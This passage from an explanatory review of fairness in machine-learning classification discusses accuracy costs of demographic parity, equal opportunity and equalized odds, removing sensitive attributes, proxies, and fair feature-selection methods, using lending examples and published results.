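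Menon and Williamson's λ has no fixed relation to the size of the resulting gap. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) shows how to find the most accurate rule for any permitted gap. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms, with accuracy in place of power and the gap in place of the false-alarm rate.

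They also prove that the trade-off curve is convex, so removing each further point of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as removing the one before. If removing a 20-point gap lowers accuracy by 3 points, then halving the gap lowers it by at most 1.5. The proof covers all possible classifiers, including those that make some decisions at random. The curve for a limited family of models can still be non-convex, and Wei and Niethammer's method was designed for that case.

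### Requirements that a perfect classifier meets

A perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds even when base rates differ, so base rates alone are not enough to show that either requirement reduces accuracy. As a classifier's accuracy approaches 100%, the accuracy lost by imposing either requirement shrinks to zero, while the accuracy lost by imposing demographic parity approaches Kamiran and Calders's figure.

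An imperfect classifier may have to pay for either requirement. The ten borrowers, with their actual outcomes, show how the costs can differ:

| Requirement | Most accurate rule based on the scores | Correct predictions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve men above 0.65 and women above 0.40 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | Approve all the men, and women above 0.40 | 9 |
| Equalized odds | Approve men above 0.65 and the woman at 0.85, and toss a coin for the woman at 0.45 | 8.5 on average |
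| Demographic parity | Approve men above 0.65 and women above 0.30 | 8 |

Equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy here, because approving all the men adds one bad loan and avoids one wrongful refusal. Equalized odds rules out approving all the men, because the only man who defaulted would receive a loan and none of the three women who defaulted would. The coin toss lowers the women's true positive rate to the men's 75%.

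For equal opportunity, the best threshold depends on the probability that a person with given features and a positive label belongs to group 1. Menon and Williamson show that the correction multiplies the probability of a positive label, whereas the correction for demographic parity adds to the threshold. Equalized odds imposes two constraints, so Zeng and colleagues use two adjustable numbers instead of a single λ.

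### Plug-in estimates

These formulas require the true probabilities, which nobody knows. A plug-in estimate replaces them with a model's estimates. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, give a procedure for demographic parity when the classifier can use A:

1. Train any standard model, without a fairness constraint, to estimate the probability of a positive label from the features and A.
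2. Calculate each group's share of the data, p₁ and p₀.
3. Choose a number t, and set the thresholds at ½ + t/(2p₁) for group 1 and ½ − t/(2p₀) for group 0.
4. Measure the gap in positive predictions. If it is already small enough at t = 0, stop, because the estimated cost is zero.
5. Otherwise adjust t until the gap reaches the permitted size. The gap between group 1 and group 0 never widens as t rises, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the right value quickly.

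With Adult's group sizes and t = 0.1, the thresholds would be about 0.57 for men and 0.35 for women. To draw the whole curve, the analyst repeats the search for several permitted gaps and measures accuracy on test data each time. Only the thresholds change, so the analyst doesn't have to retrain the model. Cruz and Hardt's procedure applies the same idea to equalized odds.

If the classifier cannot use A when it makes predictions, Menon and Williamson's version needs one model to estimate P(Y = 1 | x) and another to estimate P(A = 1 | x), and the formula with λ combines them. The second model is the one an analyst would train to measure proxy strength. Its AUC alone does not determine the loss in accuracy, which also depends on whether the people whose features reveal their group are close to the decision threshold. Menon and Williamson tested the method on German Credit, with age above 25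 as the sensitive attribute and logistic regression for both models. It generally matched a method that builds the constraint into training, and had lower balanced error at the strictest fairness levels.

Poor probability estimates lead to poor thresholds, so a plug-in curve tends to make fairness look harder to achieve than it is. Apart from sampling error, every point on the curve is a result that a classifier achieved on real labels. The estimated accuracy loss can still be too low, because the unrestricted model may also fall short of its best possible accuracy. If it falls 3 percentage points short and the fair model falls 2 points short of its own best, the estimate is one point too low.

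### Estimates from soft labels

A soft label is the probability that an example's label is positive, rather than a 0 or 1. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best possible fairness-accuracy curve from soft labels and group membership, without features or a trained classifier.

Their method extends a simple estimate of the lowest possible error without a fairness requirement. If a person's soft label is c, the best prediction is wrong with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. The average of these probabilities over everyone is the minimum error rate. For the ten borrowers, again treating scores as true probabilities, this minimum is 25.5%. Under demographic parity, some people receive the less likely prediction, which raises the average to 31.5%. The difference is the 6-point loss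 of accuracy calculated above.

Sharma and colleagues first use part of the data to estimate the group shares and thresholds, then use the rest to estimate the error and the gap. They search for the correction that gives each desired gap, under either demographic parity or equal opportunity. They prove that the estimates for any fixed correction approach the true values as the data grow, if the soft labels are exact and their distribution is smooth. By their formula, guaranteeing an error-rate estimate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 34,500 people for the second step alone, although the method may need fewer in practice.

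Sharma and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known probabilities, on photographs that several people had labeled, and on the Adult dataset. Averaged over five runs, the estimated curves lay below those of nearly all the competing algorithms, as a best possible curve should, and varied the least. One competitor, MIFPO, produced still lower curves for demographic parity. They attribute this to MIFPO being based on a different lower bound, which need not match what the best classifier can achieve.

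The Adult result is the weakest of the three because its soft labels came from a logistic regression model. A plug-in analysis checks predictions against real outcomes, but here the model's probabilities replace those outcomes. If the model is overconfident, the estimated minimum error will be too low, and showing that every competing classifier has a higher error proves little. Soft labels for loans also have to come from a model, because each borrower repays or defaults only once, whereas several people can label the same photograph. The method also requires each person's group to set the thresholds, so it does not estimate the unavoidable loss of accuracy for an attribute-blind classifier. Sharma and colleagues suggest ways to extend it to that case.

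### One network for the whole curve

Taufiq and colleagues estimate what a particular kind of model can achieve, which may be less than the theoretical best. On the Adult dataset, they compared several existing fairness methods with a theoretical curve from earlier research, and none reached it.

Taufiq and colleagues train a single neural network that takes the weight on fairness, λ, as an extra input, instead of training a separate network for each weight. λ varies at random during training, so the network learns to predict suitably for any value. The analyst then enters different values of λ and records the accuracy and fairness gap for each. In their experiments, the single network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

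They then use data kept out of training to put confidence limits around the curve. If, with 95% confidence, the network is at least 80% accurate and has a gap of at most 7 points, then the smallest gap attainable at 80% accuracy is also at most 7 points. This upper limit holds even if the network is badly trained, because a better one could only have a smaller gap. An organization can use the limit to check a supplier's classifier. If the classifier is 80% accurate and its gap is clearly above 7 points, a fairer one with equal accuracy almost certainly exists. Across their experiments, 45% of the results from adversarial training, the approach Zhao and Gordon used, lay above the upper limit.

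To show that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable, an analyst needs the lower limit, which is harder to establish because a gap of at least 5 points in one network does not rule out a gap of 2 in another. The lower limit therefore depends on how far the network falls short of the best one, which is unknown. Taufiq and colleagues estimate this shortfall by training a few ordinary networks with randomly chosen weights. If any of these networks beats the main one, the researchers reduce the lower limit by the largest shortfall. Two extra networks were usually enough, and they changed the limit for only 2 of 12 curves, both on the Adult dataset. Almost no result from a competing method fell below the lower limits.

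Those checks make the lower limit plausible but do not prove it, since all the networks could share the same weakness. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall tends to vanish as the training data grow. The problem is worse with small datasets, because the method needs separate data for training and for the confidence limits. The network may be far from the best possible, and the limits may be too wide to be useful.

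## Removing only the sensitive attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute lowers the best attainable accuracy only if knowing the group would change some predictions. This happens when, among people with the same remaining features, the probability of a positive label is above the decision threshold in one group and below it in another. An attribute can therefore predict the label well without improving accuracy. Deletion also doesn't lower the best attainable accuracy when the remaining features reveal the attribute, but then any gap between the groups' predictions remains too.

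### The condition for zero cost

If a classifier can use A, the Bayes-optimal rule compares P(Y = 1 | x, a), the probability of a positive label for someone with features x in group a, with ½. Without A, it has only the average over the groups, weighted by how common each group is among people with those features:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(A = a | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, a)

If every group's probability is on the same side of ½, so is the average, and the prediction is the same with or without A. If one group is above ½ and another is below, both get the same prediction without A, and it is wrong more often than right for one of them. The formula given earlier for changed predictions then gives the loss in accuracy, with P(Y = 1 | x, a) in place of P(Y = 1 | x). The same condition applies at other thresholds.

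A stricter condition is that Y and A are conditionally independent given X, so the group adds no information about the label once the features are known. This guarantees that removing A doesn't reduce accuracy, but it isn't necessary, because the groups' probabilities can differ and still be on the same side of the threshold. It becomes necessary only if the guarantee must hold at every possible threshold, since some threshold always lies between two different probabilities.

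Conditional independence often fails because the data omit something important. Kamiran and Calders give the example of borrowers whose families would help with the mortgage if they lost their jobs. A bank cannot easily observe this support. If it is more common in some ethnic groups, ethnicity helps predict repayment even among applicants with identical files.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

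Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups. The only feature besides group is a test result, which is high for half of each group. In group 1, 80% of applicants with a high result and 40% of those with a low result would repay. In group 2, the figures are 60% and 20%. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone with a high result and refuse everyone else, which is the correct decision for 700 people. If group is removed from the data, the probability of repayment is 70% for a high result and 30% for a low one, so the most accurate rule and its accuracy stay the same.

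Removing the group attribute makes the predicted probabilities worse, and the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.70. If the lender can grant only 250 loans, it can no longer pick out group 1's high scorers, and the share of its borrowers who repay falls from 80% to 70%. The lender can also lose profit without losing accuracy. If a repaid loan earns 300 euros and a default loses 700, a loan breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.7, so that is the right approval threshold. A lender that can use the group approves only group 1's high scorers and expects to earn 25,000 euros. Without the group, its best expected profit is zero.

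If only 45% of group 2's high scorers would repay and the other numbers stay the same, a classifier that can use the group rejects them and is 68.75% accurate. A classifier that can't use the group approves all high scorers, because 62.5% of them would repay, and is 66.25% accurate. Hiding the group therefore lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The whole loss is in group 2, where accuracy drops from 67.5% to 62.5%.

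If the lender then adds a feature that reveals the group exactly, the cost returns to zero, and so does the original gap in approvals:

| Repayment rate of group 2's high scorers | Accuracy with the group | Accuracy without it | Approval gap with the group | Approval gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 45% | 68.75% | 66.25% | 50 points | 0 points |
| 45%, and another feature reveals the group | 68.75% | 68.75% | 50 points | 50 points |

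An imperfect proxy for the group can restore much of the approval gap but little of the lost accuracy. If the proxy matches the group for 85% of people in each group, regardless of their test results and repayment, the best predictions are the same as without it. At 90%, the classifier refuses high scorers whom the proxy places in group 2. The approval gap returns to 40 points, but the accuracy lost by hiding the group falls only from 2.5 points to 1.75.

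### Deletion can leave the gap in place

Fairness through unawareness relies on the hope that a classifier without the sensitive attribute will treat groups alike. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the attribute on four datasets. On Adult, deleting sex barely changed the gap in positive predictions between men and women, which went from 16.48 to 16.65 percentage points. On a Dutch census dataset, deletion roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92. They call the persistence of a gap after deletion the redlining effect.

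Kamiran and Calders point out that deleting the sex attribute would not satisfy Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, because the act also covers unfavorable treatment based on characteristics that generally belong to one sex.

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, repeated the test on Adult with logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting. In the data, women were 36% as likely as men to have high incomes. They measured the same ratio in each model's predictions, using ten-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each tenth of the data after training it on the rest. Deleting sex barely changed the ratio or the accuracy. They conclude that the models reconstructed sex from the other features. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if sex rarely changed a prediction even when it was included. Measuring how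 well the other features predict sex would help distinguish the two explanations.

Besse and colleagues also show why a common legal test for discrimination can miss this. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and checks whether the decision changes. A model without sex as an input always passes, however large the gap between its results for men and women. They also built a model that uses sex and still passes, because it scores everyone once as a man and once as a woman and gives them the better result. This barely changed the model's errors or the ratio between the groups.

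Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019), in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, found more benefit from deleting the sensitive attribute. They trained decision trees and random forests on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on German Credit, with age, using 30 random seeds per configuration. Deletion had little effect on predictive performance, sometimes improving it, and usually made the predictions fairer. The main exception came when they balanced the training data by discarding records until every combination of group and label was equally common. Deletion then often made the predictions less fair.

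Valentim and colleagues did not tune their models and grouped most numeric features into four ranges, which may explain the small gains in performance. Their results on the Adult dataset also differ from those of Besse and colleagues, which suggests that how deleting the sensitive attribute affects fairness depends on the model and data preparation as well as the dataset.

### Four public-policy problems

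Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested deleting the sensitive attribute on four problems in which an organization must decide where to direct help or inspections first. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from the school crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

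| Outcome to predict | Deleted attribute | Records | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to jail within a year, among people with mental health needs in Johnson County, Kansas | Race | 61,192 people | Somewhat less fair on average |
| Housing violation within a year, San Jose | Median income | 4,593 properties | No effect on fairness or precision |
| Student not returning to school next year, El Salvador | Age relative to grade | 801,242 students | Somewhat fairer, with a moderate loss of precision |
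| School project not fully funded within four months | Poverty level | 210,310 projects | Somewhat fairer |

Lamba and colleagues trained many kinds of model on earlier records and tested them on later ones, as an agency would use them. They measured precision among the top k cases, where k was the number the organization could handle, from 500 people in Johnson County to 10,000 students in El Salvador. They measured fairness by comparing true positive rates, because the greater harm falls on people who need help and do not get it. Before any intervention, these rates differed between groups by 30% to 100%, and removing the sensitive attribute did not close the gap in any of the four problems.

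The loss of precision in El Salvador is not surprising, because being old for one's grade may itself help to predict dropping out, and a ranking can get worse even when accuracy at a threshold of ½ does not, as with the 250 loans. Removing the attribute can also make predictions less fair, because a model may need it to find patterns that hold only in the disadvantaged group. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed the disparities in all four problems without an appreciable loss of precision.

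### When the model cannot use the attribute

The condition for losing no accuracy applies to the best possible classifier, but a real model may be too simple to benefit from the sensitive attribute. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a single feature x perfectly predicts the label in two groups, but in opposite directions. The label is positive when x is above zero in the majority and when x is below zero in the minority.

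Suppose there are 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both groups. The most accurate linear rule that ignores the group classifies everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly, so it is 90% accurate. A linear rule that includes the group as an input still gives x the same weight in both groups, although they need opposite weights. It can only move the minority's threshold, for instance so far that everyone in the minority gets a positive prediction. Half of those predictions are correct, which raises overall accuracy to 95%. A separate linear rule for each group would classify everyone correctly.

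Removing the group therefore lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points in this example, but comparing linear models with and without it would show a drop of only 5. An experiment may find no drop because its model could not combine the attribute with the other features. Flexible models such as gradient boosting can often learn such combinations on their own, which is another reason to start from a strong baseline.

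Dwork and colleagues call the accuracy lost by using one classifier for all groups the cost of coupling. They prove that in the worst case this loss is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size, even though a tree can split on the group. The worst cases are constructed, and the loss may be much smaller on real data. They also tried separate classifiers for each group on 47 public datasets, using the first binary feature as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Performance improved on many datasets and got worse on far fewer.

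Studies with real sensitive attributes found smaller benefits. On Adult, Besse and colleagues trained a separate model for each sex, which narrowed the gap somewhat and left accuracy about the same. The gap narrowed more for logistic regression and the decision tree than for gradient boosting, as expected if boosting had already learned most of the differences between the sexes. Lamba and colleagues got similar results on their four policy problems whether they trained a separate model for each group or chose the best shared model for each group.

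### The cost of group-blindness under a fairness requirement

A fairness requirement changes how much the sensitive attribute improves accuracy. In the example where 45% of group 2's high scorers would repay, hiding the group lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. If the lender must also satisfy demographic parity, hiding the group doesn't lower accuracy, because the best rule that uses the group then approves all the high scorers too. In other cases the requirement makes the attribute more useful, because the classifier has to treat groups differently to equalize their outcomes.

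*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives the best fair classifiers for several sensitive attributes at once, treating each combination, such as Black women, as a group. As with a single attribute, a classifier that uses the sensitive attributes needs only one threshold per group, while one that doesn't must estimate each person's group from the other features.

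Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study what this guesswork costs. For equal opportunity with two groups, the best attribute-blind rule makes a positive prediction when

P(Y = 1 | x) × (2 − λD(x)) > 1

D(x) = P(A = 1 | x, Y = 1) / q₁ − P(A = 0 | x, Y = 1) / q₀

Here λ is the weight on fairness, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of the whole population that belong to each group and have a positive label. D(x) indicates which group a person probably belongs to, and it is close to zero when the features reveal little about this. In that case, the rule may need a very large λ to narrow the gap. Hou and Zhang prove that the absolute value of λ never exceeds 1 if the classifier can use the group. If it cannot, in some cases λ grows in inverse proportion to the permitted gap, so halving the permitted gap roughly doubles λ.

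They illustrate the cost with artificial data that have five features and known probabilities. The table gives the lowest possible error rates:

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Attribute-blind error | Attribute-aware error | Cost of blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 21.7% | 15.5% | 6.2 points |
| 14 points | 23.5% | 15.7% | 7.8 points |
| 8 points | 26.3% | 16.1% | 10.2 points |

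Tightening the requirement from 20 points to 8 adds 0.6 points of error when the classifier can use group membership, but 4.6 points when it cannot. No algorithm can avoid these increases, because they come from missing information.

Limited data reduce accuracy further. An attribute-blind method has to estimate group membership as well as the label, and Hou and Zhang prove that a large λ magnifies the resulting errors. They trained classifiers on 1,000 of the artificial records and used another 1,000 to set the correction. With a permitted gap of 8 points, the attribute-blind classifier had an error rate of 31.2%, 4.9 points above its best possible rate, while the attribute-aware classifier had an error rate of 18.3%, 2.2 points above its own best. Part of the excess error in both cases arises because the method is set to a gap well below the permitted one, so that random variation will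 rarely push the actual gap over the limit.

On Adult, the average error rate of Hou and Zhang's method across 100 random splits was about 15% with or without sex as an input, for every permitted gap from 4 to 10 points. But Adult is a weak test, since tightening the fairness requirement hardly raised the error rate of either classifier.

Yang and colleagues compared attribute-blind and attribute-aware classifiers on Adult and COMPAS, with sex, race or both as the sensitive attributes. For every fairness method, the two versions differed more on COMPAS than on Adult. The researchers suggest that the probabilities are harder to estimate on COMPAS because it is smaller. If so, some of the accuracy loss on COMPAS comes from having too few records, and more data would reduce it.

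Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, tried to estimate the loss of information without relying on a particular classifier. They trained a generator to imitate each dataset, produced a million artificial records and sorted them into 256 cells of similar people. They then used linear programming to find the most accurate rule that met given fairness requirements, with and without the sensitive attribute. When they required equal accuracy and equal false positive rates, hiding the attribute lowered accuracy by 3% on Adult and 10% on Law, a dataset about law students.

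These figures are for a rule that had to meet a demanding pair of requirements exactly. The method may also overstate the loss of accuracy, because an attribute-blind rule has to treat everyone in a cell alike, and using only 256 cells discards details that a real classifier could use to predict the label or infer the group.

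## Finding and removing proxies

Deleting the sensitive attribute often leaves the gap between groups in place, because proxies still reveal who belongs to which group. Some organizations therefore look for the proxies and delete them too. How much this reduces accuracy depends on how much a proxy helps predict the label beyond what the remaining features already provide. Removing a feature that reveals the group almost perfectly can therefore reduce accuracy very little, if the feature adds little information about the label.

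### How analysts look for proxies

The simplest check compares one feature at a time with the sensitive attribute. Analysts often use correlation, or mutual information, which also detects nonlinear associations. Both average over everyone, so they can miss a feature that reveals the attribute for only a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in which 20% of people belong to the group of interest. One feature had a value that only 1% of people shared, and 92% of those people belonged to the group. Yet the feature's correlation with group membership was 0.19, and its AUC for predicting membership was 0.51, barely above chance.

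Sharma proposes looking at the most revealing part of a feature instead. The test divides the feature's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of group members, and flags the feature if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population. B, the strength of evidence the analyst requires, is how many times more common the region's values must be among group members than among other people. With B = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, T is 83%. A fixed cut-off would treat groups unequally, because a cut-off of 95% requires a B of about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of the population but only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

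On the Adult dataset, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that reveal Asian or Pacific Islander race. Mutual information ranked the United States above all three because it gives more weight to common values than to rare but revealing ones.

Checking features one at a time also misses combinations. Suppose 25 yes-or-no features each match a person's sex 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any one of them predicts sex with an AUC of 0.60, but nine together reach 0.80, and all 25 reach 0.92. A lender that deletes every feature with an AUC above 0.65 would delete none of them. Real features overlap, so each extra one usually adds less than in this example. Sharma acknowledges that features can pass the test individually and still reveal the group jointly. Detecting this requires measuring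 the proxy strength (sAUC) of all the features together.

A conditional independence test is narrower. It checks whether a feature still helps to predict A once the analyst knows certain other features. Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate why this matters with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Women had applied more often than men to departments with strict admission requirements. A test that conditions on department can separate this link between sex and admission from any others, but somebody still has to decide whether the department is a fair reason for the difference.

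### Proxy strength in eight cases

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured proxy strength on five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. They used two sensitive attributes for Adult, giving eight cases. To test how proxies interact with label bias, they changed positive labels to negative ones for members of the disadvantaged group, only in the training and validation data, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images.

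| Dataset and sensitive attribute | sAUC | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of the group's positive labels changed | Gap with all of them changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime rates of US communities, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Photographs of skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
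| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The wrong labels widened the gap most where proxies were strong. On Adult, changing all of the women's positive labels to negative cut their true positive rate from 53% to 5%, while the men's fell only from 61% to 60%. The model could identify women from the other features, so it learned to give them in particular negative predictions.

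The gap on COMPAS is small because the false labels harmed both groups. The proxies for race were weak, so the model could not easily distinguish the groups and applied the wrong labels to everyone. The true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants, and balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 55%.

The eight cases also differ in group sizes and base rates, so the table alone cannot show that proxies caused the pattern. Ceccon and colleagues provide better evidence by weakening the proxies within a dataset. They deleted the feature most correlated with the sensitive attribute, retrained the models, and repeated this until the remaining features predicted the attribute no better than chance. On both Adult and Folktables, the false labels widened the gap less as the proxies weakened. The effect was larger on Adult, which had stronger proxies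 to begin with.

They also tried deleting only the strongest proxy, this time without changing any labels. On Adult, this greatly narrowed the gaps between married and unmarried people in both approval rates and true positive rates. On Folktables, where the gaps were already small, it made almost no difference. The number of training records from the disadvantaged group mattered little. Even removing all of them left the gap in true positive rates nearly unchanged in most cases.

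### What decides the cost

Removing two equally strong proxies can have very different effects on accuracy. For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 women and 500 men. The lender decides 600 of the applications on payment records alone and approves equal numbers of women and men among them. The other 400 applicants, also half women and half men, have mixed records, and half of them would repay.

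Removing a proxy can close a large gap in approval rates with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender also knows which applicants have a certain store's loyalty card, and that 90% of the women and 10% of the men have one. Among applicants with mixed records, 52% of cardholders and 48% of the others would repay, whatever their sex. The most accurate rule approves the 200 cardholders and refuses the 200 others, which is correct for 208 of the 400. Without the card, no rule would be correct for more than 200 on average. Across all applicants, deleting the card data lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and closes a 32-point gap in approval rates between women and men.

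**A predictive proxy.** Suppose the same 90% of women and 10% of men hold public-sector jobs instead of loyalty cards. Among applicants with mixed records, 80% of public employees would repay, compared with 20% of the others. The lender judges 320 of these 400 applicants correctly if it uses job sector and 200 if it doesn't. Deleting this feature closes the same 32-point gap but lowers overall accuracy by 12 points.

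The two features reveal sex equally well but differ in how far they move the probability of repayment away from ½. Deleting a feature, like deleting the sensitive attribute, lowers accuracy only if the feature moves some people across the decision threshold.

The effect of deleting a feature also depends on which features remain. If the lender also records each applicant's employer, deleting only the sector column changes neither accuracy nor the gap, because the employer's name reveals the sector. Deleting only the employer's name would not lower accuracy either, but deleting both columns lowers it by 12 points. An analyst who tests deletions one at a time can therefore miss the loss of accuracy from removing all the proxies together.

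### Methods for choosing which features to drop

The simplest method is to suppress the features most correlated with A, as Ceccon and colleagues did in their experiment. This method does not use the label, so it would treat the loyalty card and the public-sector job alike. A high correlation also does not guarantee that deleting a feature will make a model fairer, and some deletions make the disparity between groups worse. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes an audit in which the analyst drops one feature, retrains the model, and recalculates how unevenly its errors fall on the groups. The audit also tests whether the remaining disparity is statistically significant.

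Causal selection tries to distinguish between features that transmit the influence of A and features that do not. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) presents two such algorithms, SeqSel and GrpSel. They work as follows:

1. The analyst names the admissible features, through which the sensitive attribute may legitimately affect decisions. The department in the Berkeley example could be one.
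2. The algorithm tests whether each other feature is independent of A, given some subset of the admissible features. It admits those that pass.
3. It tests whether each remaining feature is independent of the label, given the admissible features and those it has already admitted. It admits those that pass, because they add nothing to the prediction.
4. It rejects the rest, which reveal the group and also help to predict the label.

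SeqSel tests features one by one, while GrpSel tests them in groups and randomly splits a group in half whenever it fails. If 10 out of 1,000 features fail, GrpSel runs roughly 100 tests in step 2 for each subset of admissible features, instead of the 1,000 that SeqSel runs. Both algorithms reject the kind of feature whose removal can lower accuracy.

Ling and colleagues object that there is no clear criterion for choosing admissible features, and that a different choice can turn an unfair feature into a fair one. Their algorithm, FairCFS, does not require admissible features and uses Markov blankets instead. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of features that, once known, makes all other features useless for predicting that variable.

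1. Find the Markov blankets of the label and of the sensitive attribute. Only features in the label's blanket are candidates.
2. If a candidate is outside the sensitive attribute's blanket, admit it if it is independent of A given that blanket.
3. If a candidate is in both blankets, admit it if it is independent of A given some subset of the other features in the sensitive attribute's blanket.

These tests do not guarantee that the selected features hide the group. Suppose sex affects occupation, occupation affects income, and income affects repayment. Once occupation is known, income adds no information about sex, so FairCFS can select income and leave out occupation. But income alone can still help predict the applicant's sex.

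*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to features that arrive one at a time. Its algorithm, FairSFS, first tests whether a new feature depends on A, given the features already linked to A. If so, the feature joins that list. Otherwise, FairSFS selects it if it helps to predict the label beyond the features selected so far. The algorithm also rechecks the list and selects any feature that is independent of A on its own but helps to predict the label. Each test depends on the features processed earlier, so the order of arrival can affect which features are selected.

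A different approach scores sets of features for accuracy and fairness together. Ling and colleagues' Auto algorithm trains a classifier on each feature alone and keeps the feature with the best score. It then tries adding each remaining feature, keeps the best combination, and repeats this step for up to 100 rounds. Auto needs no causal assumptions, but it can keep a strong proxy if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss in fairness.

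People can also judge which features are fair to use, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed in *The case for process fairness in learning* (2016). They surveyed people about individual features and rated a classifier's fairness by the share of people who approved of all the features it used. They also asked whether a feature would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, or if it widened the disparity between groups. Lenders already rely on similar judgments and often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", according to interviews by Black and colleagues (2026), cited by Sharma. How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the people judging the features object to strong predictors.

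### What the methods cost in accuracy

Ling and colleagues compared FairCFS, SeqSel and Auto on seven datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression. The baseline, CFS, searches for the label's Markov blanket without accounting for fairness.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | CFS | Auto | SeqSel | FairCFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 67.6% | 67.9% | 63.0% | 57.2% |
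| German Credit, age | 72.7% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Credit card clients, sex | 80.6% | 79.7% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Law students, race | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Online university students, sex | 68.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| School students, mathematics, sex | 91.9% | 81.3% | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| School students, Portuguese, sex | 92.8% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 92.8% |

The trade-off is clearest on COMPAS. With the CFS features, the gap in positive predictions between men and women was 24.1 percentage points. SeqSel reduced it to 10.4 points and lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. FairCFS reduced it to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy by 10.4 points. Auto changed neither accuracy nor the gap.

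FairCFS lost a lot of accuracy for the amount it narrowed the gap. According to Kamiran and Calders's formula, reversing predictions at random would narrow the gap as much and lower accuracy by at most 3.6 points, whatever the sizes of the groups. The formula is only approximate, and the method requires using sex to make decisions. An organization that is not allowed to do that has fewer alternatives to dropping features.

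Ling and colleagues conclude that FairCFS is about as accurate as the other methods and fairer. But on three of the larger datasets, the fairness gap between groups was exactly zero when FairCFS was used with logistic regression. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction also has a gap of zero. On the credit card data, accuracy was 77.88%, which is the share of clients who did not default. The selected features probably gave the model nothing useful to learn from, which balanced accuracy would have shown.

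The loss also depended on the classifier. On COMPAS, FairCFS lowered accuracy compared with CFS by 9.2 points for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, and by 7.1 points for k-nearest neighbors, which predicts from the most similar past records. On the credit card data, naive Bayes lost only 0.1 points, but k-nearest neighbors fell from 71.5% to 36.8%, far worse than predicting that nobody defaults. On the law data, k-nearest neighbors seemed to improve, from 80.1% to 88.6%, but it was still less accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression reached 89.0% with a gap of zero, probably by predicting that everyone would pass.

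On the school data, FairCFS lost no accuracy, but in mathematics the gap in positive predictions rose from 13.0 to 13.6 points. These datasets have only 395 and 649 students, and with so few, an independence test often misses a real link between a feature and sex. The algorithm then includes the proxy.

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of dropping features carry over to similar datasets. They inferred causal graphs from six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and generated new data from graphs that fit the original data about equally well. They trained logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. Besides deleting the sensitive attribute, they tested three standard tools that select features by how well they predict the label, without considering the sensitive attribute.

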